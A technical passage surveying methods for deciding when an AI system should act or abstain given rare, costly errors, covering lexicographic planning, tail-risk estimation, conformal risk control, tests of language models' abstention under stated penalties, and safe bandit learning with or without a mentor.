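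1. For each state, calculate the best achievable value of the first objective by repeatedly updating it from the values of the states that may come next, until the values settle.
2. In each state, discard every action whose value on the first objective is more than a small allowance η below the best.
3. Repeat the calculation for ordinary cost, using only the remaining actions, and choose the best.

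The order of priority can differ between groups of states. When it does, the algorithm works through the groups repeatedly. Wray and colleagues prove that it converges if the group with the largest error settles first and stays fixed.

The algorithm was tested on simulated car journeys using road maps of ten American cities. The car can drive itself only on main roads. The plan's first priority is a short journey time when the driver is alert, and avoiding manual driving when the driver is tired. With 10 seconds of slack on expected journey time, the plan for part of Boston takes a direct route for an alert driver and a longer self-driving route for a tired one. Planning took between 1.1 and 4.4 times as long as it did with a single weighted sum of the two objectives on the same kind of processor. The algorithm can carry out the chosen priorities, but the simulations didn't include any accidents.

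Wray and colleagues also prove that sometimes no fixed weights on the objectives reproduce the lexicographic plan. In their example, different states have opposite priorities, which a single set of weights can't reproduce. But a large enough finite weight on avoiding catastrophe does give the same plan if avoiding catastrophe comes first in every state, there is no slack, and the problem has finitely many states and actions. Such a problem has only finitely many plans without random choices, so there is a smallest nonzero difference in risk between plans. The weight is large enough if it makes that difference outweigh the largest possible saving in ordinary costs.

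### What slack permits

The slack δ limits the total sacrifice on the first objective, counted with a discount factor γ that gives each step γ times the weight of the one before. An agent that uses its full allowance η at every step sacrifices a total of

η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ).

Wray and colleagues therefore set the slack for each decision to η = (1 − γ)δ, where δ is the total slack and γ is the discount factor. This divides the total allowed risk equally among decisions, so the agent can't save its allowance for the occasions when taking a risk is most useful, as it could under a penalty for catastrophe.

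Discounting also weakens the limit. If δ is one in 10,000 and γ is 0.999, the agent may add a risk of one in 10 million at each step. Over 10 million steps, that comes to a 63% chance of catastrophe if the risks are independent. The discounted total stays at one in 10,000 because risks more than 10,000 steps away get almost no weight.

Some slack is necessary, however, when the agent has to estimate the risks. If two actions have the same true risk but slightly different estimates, an agent with no slack chooses the action with the lower estimate, however much greater its ordinary cost. Noisy estimates are almost never exactly tied, so ordinary cost would have almost no influence on the choice.

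In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) study agents that learn by trial and error. Their basic algorithm estimates each action's long-run value separately for each objective and updates the estimates after every step. To choose an action, it usually takes the objectives in order of priority and, for each one, keeps only the actions within a tolerance τ of the best, but it sometimes tries a random action. They prove that the algorithm converges to the correct lexicographic policy if, among other conditions, the rewards are bounded and τ is smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions.

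This condition on τ is hard to meet when catastrophes are rare. With a tolerance of one in a thousand, the rule treats an action with no risk and an action with a one-in-a-million risk as tied, and chooses between them on ordinary cost. The designer usually can't know the smallest difference between actions in advance. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any tolerance, the eventual loss on the first objective is at most τ/(1 − γ), the same formula as for slack. With τ at one in a thousand and γ at 0.999, that limit is 1, which no probability can exceed anyway.

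The proof also requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, including the catastrophic ones. Skalse and colleagues say that their algorithms learn a safe final policy but don't guarantee safety during learning. An agent that could cause real catastrophes would therefore have to learn in a simulation.

A second family of their algorithms adjusts the agent's behaviour directly. It improves the second objective while using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the first within a tolerance of its best value. Each update then follows a weighted sum of the objectives, so the weights again imply how much avoiding catastrophe counts relative to the second objective. The designer doesn't have to know in advance how safe the agent can be, as they would to set a budget.

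The order of the objectives matters as much as the slack. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein use lexicographic priorities with slack to reduce harmful side effects that a designer failed to anticipate. Their agent puts its assigned task first and sacrifices performance on that task only within the slack to avoid side effects. This order is sensible when side effects are a nuisance, but an agent that might cause a catastrophe would need to put avoiding it ahead of the task.

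*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) applies priorities to corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. The agent has separate utility functions for goals such as deferring to humans, keeping the off-switch usable and telling the truth, and a bounded task reward ranked last. Large gaps between the weights put the safety goals first. Nayebi proves that the agent is exactly corrigible in a one-round game where it can act, switch itself off or abstain by deferring to a human. For agents that learn these utilities imperfectly, act over many steps and create other agents, the proof bounds the probability of a safety violation. Nayebi regards learning the utilities accurately as the main remaining problem.

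Because the task reward is bounded, finite weights can produce strict priority when the agent knows what each action will do, but they don't guarantee it under risk. If the task reward can't exceed 1 and a violation subtracts 1,000, an agent that maximizes the weighted sum will never choose an action that is sure to cause a violation, but it may accept a 0.05% chance of one for a task reward above 0.5.

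## Estimating rare and extreme losses from limited data

All of these rules depend on numerical estimates. For rare high-stakes inputs, the designer may have to make those estimates from records that contain no serious errors.

### How many error-free cases are enough

Suppose a system handles n independent cases, each with the same error probability p, and makes no errors. The chance of such a record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

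p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −log 0.05 is about 3. To show with 95% confidence that p is below the Chow threshold d/c, a designer therefore needs about 3c/d error-free cases.

| Cost ratio c/d | Chow threshold | Error-free cases needed | Cases needed if one error occurs | Time to collect the error-free cases at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 300 | 470 | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 10 months |
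| 1 million | 0.0001% | 3 million | 4.7 million | 82 years |

The cases also have to be comparable to the input in question. Three million correct readings of ordinary scans don't show that a system errs less than once in a million scans of a rare tumour.

Using an upper bound on p is stricter than Chow's rule, which uses the average of p over the designer's uncertainty. If the designer's prior treats all values of p as equally likely, that average is 1/(n + 2) after n error-free cases, so at a cost ratio of a million the system can act after about a million cases. Using the 95% bound instead triples the number of cases required at any cost ratio. The choice of prior can matter far more. With a prior density proportional to p^(−0.99), which puts most of the weight on tiny values of p, 10,000 cases are enough, and the decision depends mainly on the prior.

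### The Bahadur–Savage theorem

So far, every error has caused the same known loss. If losses have no upper limit, the designer can't bound the mean loss without further assumptions. R. R. Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved a general version of this result in 1956, and the case that matters here has a short proof.

Suppose a designer wants a formula that computes an upper bound on the mean loss from n observed losses, and the bound must be correct at least 95% of the time for every distribution with a finite mean. If we modify any such distribution by adding a loss of size M with a tiny probability η, the chance that this loss appears among the n observations is at most nη, so the records almost always look as they did before. But the mean is now at least ηM, which we can make as large as we like by choosing M.

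To be correct 95% of the time for the altered distribution, the formula must give a bound of at least a billion 95% of the time. Since the records almost always look the same under both distributions, it must do so almost as often for the original. This holds however small we make η and however large a number we use in place of a billion, so the bound must be infinite at least 95% of the time, even if the true losses never exceed 1.

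A cap on losses removes the problem. If no loss can exceed M, then n loss-free cases give an upper bound of 3M/n on the mean loss, and the designer needs about 3M/d such cases to justify acting. Cutting the largest possible loss from a billion to a million cuts the number of cases needed a thousandfold. Easier safety testing is therefore another reason to restrict what a system can access.

### Estimating the tail index

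Without a cap, a designer can assume that the tail follows a power law and estimate its index a. Bruce Hill's estimator of 1975 uses the k largest costs on record. If C₁, …, C_k are those costs and u is the next largest, the estimate is

k / [log(C₁/u) + … + log(C_k/u)].

For a Pareto cost C with tail index a, the mean of log(C/u) among costs above u is 1/a, so the reciprocal of the observed average estimates a. With k observed costs above u, the standard error is about a/√k.

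With a = 1.1 and k = 100, the 95% interval runs from about 0.88 to 1.32, so the mean could be finite or infinite. Narrowing the interval enough to exclude a = 1 requires about 465 costs from the tail. If the tail is the costliest 5% of errors, the designer needs about 9,300 errors, which a system that errs on 1% of inputs would produce over about 930,000 inputs. The designer needs a precise estimate of a because the Chow threshold changes quickly when a is close to 1.

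The same uncertainty affects predictions of extreme costs. Suppose a designer has records of 10,000 errors and uses the largest 100. With the interval above, the cost that one error in a million exceeds could be 1,100 to 33,000 times the cost that one in a hundred exceeds.

Another common method fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which costs exceed a high level u:

P(C − u > y, given C > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

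Here σ is a scale and ξ equals 1/a for a power-law tail. This method is more flexible than Hill's because ξ can also be zero for a thin tail or negative for costs with an upper limit. But it also estimates σ, so at a = 1.1 its standard error for ξ is about twice as large as Hill's.

Both methods also depend on where the designer decides the tail begins. A low starting point includes costs that don't follow the power law, and a high one leaves too few costs to use. More data may not reveal the mistake. Suppose the chance that a cost exceeds t is 1/(t(1 + log t)) for t ≥ 1. The tail index is exactly 1 and the mean is infinite. But Hill's estimator would give 1.11 with unlimited data on costs above 1,000, and 1.06 with unlimited data on costs above a million, both of which wrongly imply a finite mean.

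### Averages that resist outliers

A single observation can drastically change an ordinary average. The median-of-means estimator avoids this by dividing the observations into groups, averaging each group and taking the median of those averages. When the variance is finite, its error is reliably small even if the losses are far from normally distributed.

With heavier tails, the estimate of the mean loss improves slowly as the sample size n grows. If the tail index a is between 1 and 2, the error shrinks roughly as n^(1/a − 1). With a = 1.1, halving the error takes about 2,000 times as much data. If a is 1 or less, the procedure still produces a number, but the losses have no finite mean. Even when the mean is finite, turning the estimate into an upper bound requires a known limit on how spread out the losses are, and by the Bahadur–Savage argument the data can't supply one.

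A more basic problem is that the median of group averages can miss rare errors entirely. Suppose a system errs on 0.1% of inputs, and the designer divides 1,100 inputs into 11 groups of 100. Each group has a 9.5% chance of containing an error, so the median of the groups' average losses is almost certainly zero, even if each error causes a loss of a billion. An estimator that resists outliers is therefore unsuitable when the outliers are what the designer is worried about.

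### Checking forecasts of tail risk

A designer could train a model to forecast the tail risk of each input instead of estimating one number for all inputs. Training and testing such a model requires a scoring rule that penalizes bad forecasts once the losses are known. A quantity is "elicitable" if, for some scoring rule, its true value gives the lowest expected penalty. The mean is elicitable with squared error, and VaR with a rule that penalizes overestimates and underestimates at different rates.

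CVaR is not elicitable on its own, meaning that no scoring rule always makes the true CVaR the forecast with the lowest expected penalty. At β = 0.9, a certain loss of 2 and a 5% chance of losing 4 both have a CVaR of 2. If a scoring rule made 2 the best forecast for each, it would also make 2 the best forecast for a fair coin toss between them, because any forecast's expected penalty for the coin toss is the average of its expected penalties for the two losses. But the worst 10% of the coin toss's outcomes consist of a 2.5% chance of losing 4 and a 7.5% chance of losing 2, so its true CVaR is 2.5.

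Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel proved in 2016 that VaR and CVaR are elicitable together, so a designer can compare two models that forecast both numbers. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula shows why their result is plausible. VaR is the t that minimizes the formula, and with t fixed at that value, CVaR is the mean of t + (L − t)+/(1 − β).

This still requires data. With β = 0.9999, a test on 10,000 inputs contains about one loss from the tail, so which model scores better on CVaR will depend largely on luck.

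### Conformal risk control

Conformal methods take a system that already gives each input a risk score, which may be badly wrong, and use past cases to choose a safe cut-off for the score. Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues developed, limits an average loss. The loss must be bounded and move in only one direction as the cut-off rises (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026, *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*). The past and future cases must also be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

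For an abstaining system, let s be the highest risk score at which it acts. A higher s means that it acts on more inputs, so the total loss from errors can't fall. If no error costs more than M and the designer will accept an average loss of B, the method chooses the highest s for which

(total loss on n past cases + M)/(n + 1) ≤ B.

Adding M is equivalent to assuming that the next case will have the largest possible loss. The next case is equally likely to be in any position among the n + 1 cases, so its expected loss is then at most B. This holds for any n and any distribution of losses within the cap.

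If M is a million and B is 1, the system can't act until it has about a million past cases, even if none of them contains an error. The method also counts only losses from errors, so abstaining on everything always satisfies it.

### Controlling quantiles and CVaR

Quantile risk control, which Jake Snell and colleagues introduced, bounds the whole distribution of losses, not just the average. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. Both find upper bounds that hold for all quantiles at once at a chosen confidence level, then average the relevant ones to bound VaR, CVaR or another weighted average of quantiles.

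The simpler version uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the gap between the share of n sample losses below a given level and the true share. The chance that this gap exceeds ε at any level is at most 2e^(−2nε²). With 6,000 cases and 95% confidence, ε is about 1.75%, so the method has to assign the maximum loss M to the worst 1.75% of outcomes. CVaR at β = 0.99 averages only the worst 1%, so its bound is just M. The other version uses the Berk–Jones statistic, which gives tighter bounds at the extremes.

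After n loss-free cases, a loss of M could still occur in up to 3/n of future cases, so any valid 95% upper bound on CVaR is at least about 3M/(n(1 − β)). If M is one million and β = 0.99, it takes 300 million loss-free cases to show that CVaR is below 1. VaR is much easier to bound because, with 95% confidence, the largest loss in 299 cases is at least as high as VaR at β = 0.99, however heavy the tail.

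Chen and colleagues propose a less conservative method for language models:

1. For each test prompt, generate several responses and collect human ratings of how harmful they are.
2. For each possible limit s, keep the responses with a machine-rated harm below s and record the worst human rating among them, or zero if none remain.
3. Estimate the CVaR of these worst ratings across prompts, and add a margin of error based on the normal distribution.
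4. Choose the highest s for which the estimate plus the margin is within the target, both at s and at every lower limit.

The deployed system gives only responses that score below s and declines to answer if none do. The guarantee holds however bad the machine ratings are, but worse ratings make the system discard more responses. The introduction describes the guarantee as holding for finite samples, but the main theorem establishes the chosen confidence level only as the number of prompts goes to infinity.

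Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts from a dataset on toxic text, generating 40 responses to each with LLaMA 2 7B, a small open model. An automatic toxicity scorer stood in for the human raters, and versions of it retrained on biased data supplied the machine ratings. They used 60% of the prompts to choose the limit and the rest to check it, with β between 0.5 and 0.9 and target CVaRs from 0.15 to 0.35. Their method and both versions of quantile risk control met the targets, but their method came closest and needed the fewest responses per prompt.

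With β = 0.9, the tail contains about 600 of the 6,000 prompts used to choose the limit, but catastrophes are far rarer than that. Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 leads to a disaster with a loss of M and every other loss is zero. There is a 55% chance that none of the 6,000 prompts leads to a disaster. If none does, the estimated CVaR and its margin are both zero, so the method accepts the system, although its true CVaR at β = 0.9 is M/1,000. The theorem excludes this example by assuming a continuous distribution of losses, but it still shows why a normal approximation is unreliable for rare disasters.

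### Guarantees for a population, not an input

The conformal guarantees hold on average over a population of cases, so harmless cases can offset terrible ones, as under any cap on average risk. Lawal and colleagues note that no finite-sample method can guarantee that its prediction intervals are reliable at every individual input. A designer can calibrate separately for each group of inputs, but each group then needs enough cases of its own, and these are hardest to collect for rare groups.

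The population also has to stay the same. Lawal and colleagues tested 12 ways of producing 95% prediction intervals on seven engineering datasets. When the test data resembled the training data, the conformal intervals contained at least 94.6% of the true values on every dataset. Under new conditions, such as concrete older than any tested specimen or a new kind of engine fault, intervals from the 11 methods that always gave one contained only 40% to 75% of the true values on average. The remaining method could abstain and did so on 85% of the new cases, but its intervals still contained only 67% of the few concrete strengths it predicted. Rare high-stakes inputs are often unusual in other ways, so past averages may be least reliable for them.

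### When the model may be wrong

If direct testing would take millions of cases, a designer has to rely partly on a model of how errors occur. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argue in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that when such a model gives a tiny probability of disaster, the chance that the model is flawed may matter more than the estimate. One of their examples is the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because physicists had overlooked the contribution of lithium-7.

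Let w be the probability that the model is flawed and q the probability of error if it is. The overall probability of error is

p = (1 − w) · p_model + w · q.

Suppose an error costs 10,000 times as much as abstaining, so the Chow threshold is 10^(−4). The model estimates p at 10^(−5), and the system would act. If there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong and that the true probability is 0.05, the mean becomes

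0.99 × 10^(−5) + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 5 × 10^(−4).

This is five times the threshold, so the expected-cost rule alone is enough to justify abstaining. A lower estimate from the model wouldn't change this, because the possible flaw alone contributes 5 × 10^(−4).

Unlike CVaR for a single input, this correction mainly affects rare high-stakes inputs. If an error is only ten times as bad as abstaining and the model estimates p at 2%, the same doubt raises it to 2.03%, and the system still acts. The correction therefore supports extra caution where many people want it, without requiring risk aversion. It changes the estimate of p(x) and keeps Chow's decision rule.

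Tests can limit how far someone can justify a refusal just by choosing a large w and q. After n comparable cases without an error, a flaw with error probability q contributes about w · q(1 − q)^n to the mean error probability. This contribution is greatest when q is about 1/n, where it equals about w/(2.7n), because the tests would probably have exposed a flaw with a much larger q, and a flaw with a much smaller q rarely causes an error.

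In the example, 100 error-free cases reduce the flaw's contribution to at most 0.004%. Adding the model's estimate of 0.001% gives at most 0.005%, half the threshold, so the system can act. For a cost ratio of a million and a model estimate of 10^(−7), about 4,100 error-free cases are enough if w is 1%, whereas a uniform prior on p would require about a million. A good model therefore greatly reduces the testing needed, provided that the tests include the conditions in which a flaw would appear and the designer has good grounds for the 1%.

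### Do language models respond to stated penalties?

A language model could apply Chow's rule itself if it estimated its chance of error well and used that estimate. Researchers test this by stating the payoffs in the prompt. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error loses 100, then d = 1 and c = 101, and the model should answer only when its chance of error is below about 1%.

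*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) gave multiple-choice questions to six models from the GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 families. In one version, a correct answer earned nothing and an error lost a point, so refusing was always best. The models refused only 6% to 42% of the time on graduate-level science questions, but 93% to 99% of the time when offered a gamble with the same payoffs and no question to answer. They could evidently reason about the payoffs, but mostly failed to do so while also answering a question.

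Each correct answer earned 1 point and each error lost 8. Splitting the task into separate prompts for the answer, the confidence and the decision raised the average score on the science questions from −3.47 to −1.31, which is still worse than the zero that refusing every question would have scored.

Later tests with stronger models found similar problems. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 frontier models on mathematics, medicine and science with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, while their error rates stayed above 10%. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 in its RiskEval tests and also found almost no change in abstention.

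Wang and colleagues then applied the correct threshold outside the model, to the model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this raised GPT-5-mini's normalized score for penalties of 10 or more from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models improved but still scored below zero, so abstaining on every question would have been better. Their stated confidence was far too high, and a correct decision rule can't correct that error.

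In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and stated how confident the model should be before answering. The models abstained more as the required confidence rose. Even so, at thresholds equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

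A model can abstain more often without following the confidence threshold it was given. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models. Telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a 75% threshold. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Larger models may do better. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B abstained more as the threshold rose, although it gave too little weight to its own confidence.

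Moon also tried an external threshold, after using labelled questions to correct the models' estimates of their own accuracy. At a required confidence of 50%, the threshold clearly beat the models' own decisions. But an external threshold still depends on probabilities that are accurate for the questions being asked. When Moon fitted the correction on one set of trivia questions and applied it to a set about less popular subjects, the system scored worse at 75% than if it had always abstained.

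More capable models don't automatically make better decisions about when to abstain. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 15,000 questions. They estimated a separate cost of error for each question by having language models compare the consequences of mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 61% for GPT-5, but scored slightly lower overall because it refused fewer of the questions it should have refused. Letting models reason for longer also made them more accurate on answerable questions but less likely to refuse the others.

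Training can change this behaviour. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on logic puzzles with a reward that penalised errors. A penalty of 1 cut its error rate from about 15% to below 2%, mostly because the model learned to abstain on hard puzzles. A single model trained to adjust to the penalty stated in the prompt responded only weakly. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, a 2026 paper, claims that its training method teaches models to follow confidence targets in the prompt. In Moon's experiments, the effect of such training was fragile. One model learned to abstain on 99% of questions at a required confidence of 75%, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" made it answer more than 90% of them.

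Most of these tests also involve much lower stakes than the catastrophes discussed here. A penalty of 100 makes an error about 100 times as bad as abstaining, compared with 10,000 times in the example of the flawed model. In the logic-puzzle experiment, a penalty of 20 was enough to make the model abstain on everything.

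## Learning where to abstain when one error can be unboundedly costly

The estimates in the last section came from records of past cases. An agent in a new setting may have no such records, and often it can learn how much harm acting on an input does only by trying it. If it abstains, it is safe but learns nothing. It therefore has to choose which inputs to try acting on before it knows how much harm a mistake would do.

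### Why ordinary exploration assumes recoverable errors

Researchers study this kind of learning as a "bandit" problem. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input x, chooses an action and observes the reward for that action only. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) gives the agent two options. Abstaining gives a reward of 0. Committing, which means following a policy the agent already has, gives an average reward of r(x), which is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative.

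In the notation of Chow's rule, r(x) is what the system gains by acting instead of abstaining:

r(x) = d − p(x)c(x).

An agent that knew r(x) would commit exactly when r(x) was positive, which is Chow's rule. Regret measures what the agent loses by not knowing r(x). The regret in each round is the average reward of the better option minus that of the option chosen, and total regret is the sum over all T rounds. The usual goal is for expected total regret to grow more slowly than T, so that the average loss per round approaches zero.

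Learning where to abstain is easy when losses are bounded. If an agent can lose at most 1 each time it commits, it can commit 1,000 times and lose at most 1,000, or 0.001 per round over a million rounds. Most bandit algorithms therefore begin by trying every action. Liaw and Plaut point out that this works even for heavy-tailed rewards, as long as the average reward of every action is bounded. In problems where actions have lasting effects, researchers usually assume that someone resets the agent periodically or that it can always return to any earlier state. Under all these assumptions, later rounds can make up for early mistakes, which is impossible if an agent can lose more from one error than it could gain in all the later rounds.

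### Two limits on learning

To learn safely, the agent needs some way to predict the reward for an input it has never tried. Liaw and Plaut assume that committing is beneficial at one familiar point and measure how unfamiliar an input is by its distance |x| from that point. They also assume that the average reward r(x) changes by at most m per unit of distance. At distance 10 with m = 1, the average reward could therefore be anywhere from about −10 to 1.

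Their first result is that an agent can't simply start by committing. Suppose the distance |x| has an infinite mean, as it does for a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1 or less, and let r(x) = 1 − m|x|. If the agent always commits in the first round, its expected regret in that round is at least

E[0 − (1 − m|x|)] = mE|x| − 1,

which is infinite. No later success can offset it. The same argument works if the agent commits in the first round with some fixed positive probability, or abstains for a fixed number of rounds first. It resembles the earlier problem of infinite-mean costs, except that the heavy tail now belongs to the inputs.

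Caution has limits too. Suppose every input lies at distance T, and there are two possible worlds. In one, committing always pays 1. In the other, it pays 1 − mT. Until the agent commits for the first time, it sees exactly the same thing in both worlds. If it ever commits, it loses mT − 1 in the harmful world. If it never commits, it misses a gain of T in the beneficial one. Let q be the probability that it ever commits. Averaged over the two worlds, its expected regret is at least

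q(mT − 1)/2 + (1 − q)T/2,

which is at least the smaller of (mT − 1)/2 and T/2. Both grow in proportion to T, so no algorithm can learn well in both worlds.

Liaw and Plaut conclude that the best strategy in such a setting is to abstain in every round. I don't think this follows. If the two worlds are equally likely, m = 0.5 and T is a million, an agent that commits once and then does whatever turned out better gains a million in one world and loses about 500,000 in the other. Its expected reward is about 250,000, whereas always abstaining earns nothing. With m = 2, the expected reward of committing once is about −500,000, so abstaining is better. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds in both worlds, but an agent that assigns probabilities to the two worlds could still rationally take the gamble.

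### The algorithm

When some inputs are close to the familiar point, the agent can do better. Let n be the number of dimensions of the input. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw a ball of radius ln T around the familiar point and cover it with small cubes, called bins, whose sides have length w = T^(−1/(n+2)).
2. If an input falls outside the bins, abstain.
3. If it falls inside a bin, take the average reward from earlier commits in that bin and add one margin for noise and another for variation within the bin. If the total is below zero, abstain. Otherwise, commit and update the average.

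With k earlier commits and the standard constant, the margin for noise is √(2s² ln(2T⁴)/k), where s² combines the variance of the noise with the variation within the bin. The other margin is m√n·w. The margin for noise starts out infinite, so the agent always tries a new bin at least once. After a bin fails the test, the agent abstains there permanently, because the bin's average can't change without new commits.

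Suppose the input has one dimension, T is a million, m = 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The radius is 13.8 and each bin is 0.01 wide, so there are about 2,800 bins. If committing in some bin yields −10 on average, the agent typically needs two commits to certify the bin as harmful. It needs about 115 commits if the average is −1, and about 14,000 if the average is −0.1.

So inside the radius the agent commits until it has shown that committing is harmful, while outside it the agent abstains even without evidence of harm. An agent that required proof of safety before its first commit would never commit. The radius limits the harm this optimism can do. Inside it, the average reward can't be much below −m ln T, or about −14 in the example, which is small compared with the million the agent could earn over the whole run. The radius also grows with T, because an agent that will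 act for longer has more time to benefit from what it learns.

### What the regret bound means

Liaw and Plaut prove that, up to a constant factor, expected regret is at most

(m + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(|x| ≥ ln T),

where σ measures the spread of the noise.

The first term is the loss from learning inside the radius. The agent has to make a few bad commits in each harmful bin, so using fewer bins reduces this loss. But if the bins are large, good and bad inputs share a bin, and the agent can't treat them differently. In bins where the average reward is close to zero, it may keep making small mistakes for the whole run, losing up to roughly wT in total. The chosen width balances these two losses.

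This term becomes much larger in higher dimensions. If we ignore the logarithms, regret per round falls as T^(−1/(n+2)), so halving it takes 8 times as many rounds in one dimension and 4,096 times as many in ten. In one dimension with a million rounds, the logarithms multiply the first term by about 190, which makes the bound larger than the million that the agent could gain. The theorem therefore guarantees eventual success but provides little information about a run of that length.

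The second term is the gain lost by abstaining outside the radius, which is at most 1 per abstention. This term soon becomes negligible if the distance has a thin-tailed distribution, such as a normal one. If the distance has a power-law tail with index a, the share of inputs outside the radius falls only as (ln T)^(−a), up to constants, as the table shows.

| Rounds T | Radius | Outside, a = 0.5 | Outside, a = 1 | Outside, a = 2 |
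|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 38% | 14% | 2.1% |
| 1 million | 13.8 | 27% | 7% | 0.5% |
| 1 trillion | 27.6 | 19% | 4% | 0.1% |

With a = 1, the agent abstains on about 7% of inputs in a run of a million rounds because they are too unfamiliar. Halving that share takes a trillion rounds. These abstentions count as regret only if committing would have been beneficial. A designer who knows the tail index can choose a larger radius, such as a small power of T, but the agent then has more bins to explore and can lose more in the outer ones.

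### Simulations

Liaw and Plaut ran simulations with one-dimensional inputs for up to 500,000 rounds, repeating each run ten times. The inputs came from either a normal distribution with variance 5 or a Cauchy distribution centred at zero, with a tail index of 1. The reward for committing was either 1 for every input or 1 − |x|. They compared their algorithm with always committing, always abstaining and Lipschitz UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm that explores every region regardless of how unfamiliar it is.

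When the reward for committing was always 1, both learning algorithms did well and always abstaining did worst. When the reward was 1 − |x|, always committing did very badly. The standard algorithm still succeeded with normally distributed inputs, because inputs extremely far from zero almost never appeared. With Cauchy inputs, the standard algorithm had enormous regret, while the cautious algorithm learned where to commit. Always abstaining avoids large losses with Cauchy inputs, but it misses an average gain of 0.5 − (ln 2)/π ≈ 0.28 per round, or about 140,000 over the longest run.

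The simulations illustrate the theory well, but they are an easy test because the simulated rewards satisfy the theory's assumptions. Liaw and Plaut call the simulations basic and found no risk-sensitive bandit algorithm that would have made a fair comparison.

### Where the assumptions may fail

To use the algorithm, the designer must know how fast rewards can change and how noisy they are. If the designer sets m too low, a region just inside the radius may be far more dangerous than expected. In practice, rewards can also change abruptly between similar actions. For a software agent, a command that deletes temporary files may differ by only a few characters from one that deletes the backups. A useful measure of distance would have to place these commands far apart, and the designer might already need to understand the danger to construct such a measure.

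Inputs must also come from the same distribution throughout. Liaw and Plaut list shifts in this distribution and abrupt changes in reward as problems for future work. They add that the algorithm wastes the information a commit in one bin provides about neighbouring bins.

I think the assumption about noise is the most serious limitation for rare high-stakes errors. The unbounded losses in this model come from distance, while rewards at any one input are assumed to vary around their average with thin tails. Suppose committing in a familiar bin usually pays 1 but loses 10 million once in a million rounds. The average reward is about −9, so the agent should abstain. But after 100,000 commits, there is a 90% chance that it has seen only rewards of 1, and it will keep committing. The theorem covers this case because any bounded loss counts as thin-tailed noise if σ is large enough, but here σ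 would be about two million, and the agent would need trillions of commits to certify the bin as harmful.

Finally, an agent in the model can recover from any error if it continues for long enough. Losing a million ruins a run of a million rounds, but the agent can make up for it over a trillion rounds. Liaw and Plaut suggest modelling catastrophes as traps that the agent can never leave, as researchers have done for some agents that can ask for help.

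### Asking a mentor

An agent with a mentor can learn about a dangerous action without trying it. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do in any round. The payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximize the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's.

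The goal is stricter than in ordinary bandit problems. Because small risks add up over many rounds, total regret, not just average regret per round, must approach zero as runs get longer. The share of rounds in which the agent asks for help must also approach zero.

They assume that the mentor always answers, follows a fixed policy and shows the agent which action that policy would take. The mentor can be imperfect, but they recommend one who is almost always safe, because matching a dangerous mentor would achieve little. They also assume that the mentor's advice carries over to similar inputs. If the agent uses the mentor's action for input x′ on input x instead, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most m|x − x′|.

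Even these assumptions aren't enough. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a range divided into 10,000 equal sections. Each section has its own safe action, chosen by a coin toss, so advice about one section is useless in another. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle. With m = 1, the wrong action carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks for help 1,000 times in a million rounds can learn the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. It guesses in the rest and is wrong about 450,000 times, for an expected 11 catastrophes, although a mentor would have avoided all of them. Plaut and colleagues prove that any agent that asks for help in a share of rounds approaching zero has a worst-case regret that approaches 1, the highest possible value.

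The agent can succeed if it knows a set of possible mentor policies that is, by standard measures, simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers it when the policy disagrees with the mentor's answers. In each round, it picks a policy and looks for the nearest earlier input on which the mentor recommended the action that policy proposes. If that input is too far away, the agent asks for help. The weights keep mistakes infrequent, and the distance check ensures that each one is small. Unlike Liaw and Plaut's agent, this one never observes its payoffs and doesn't need to know m.

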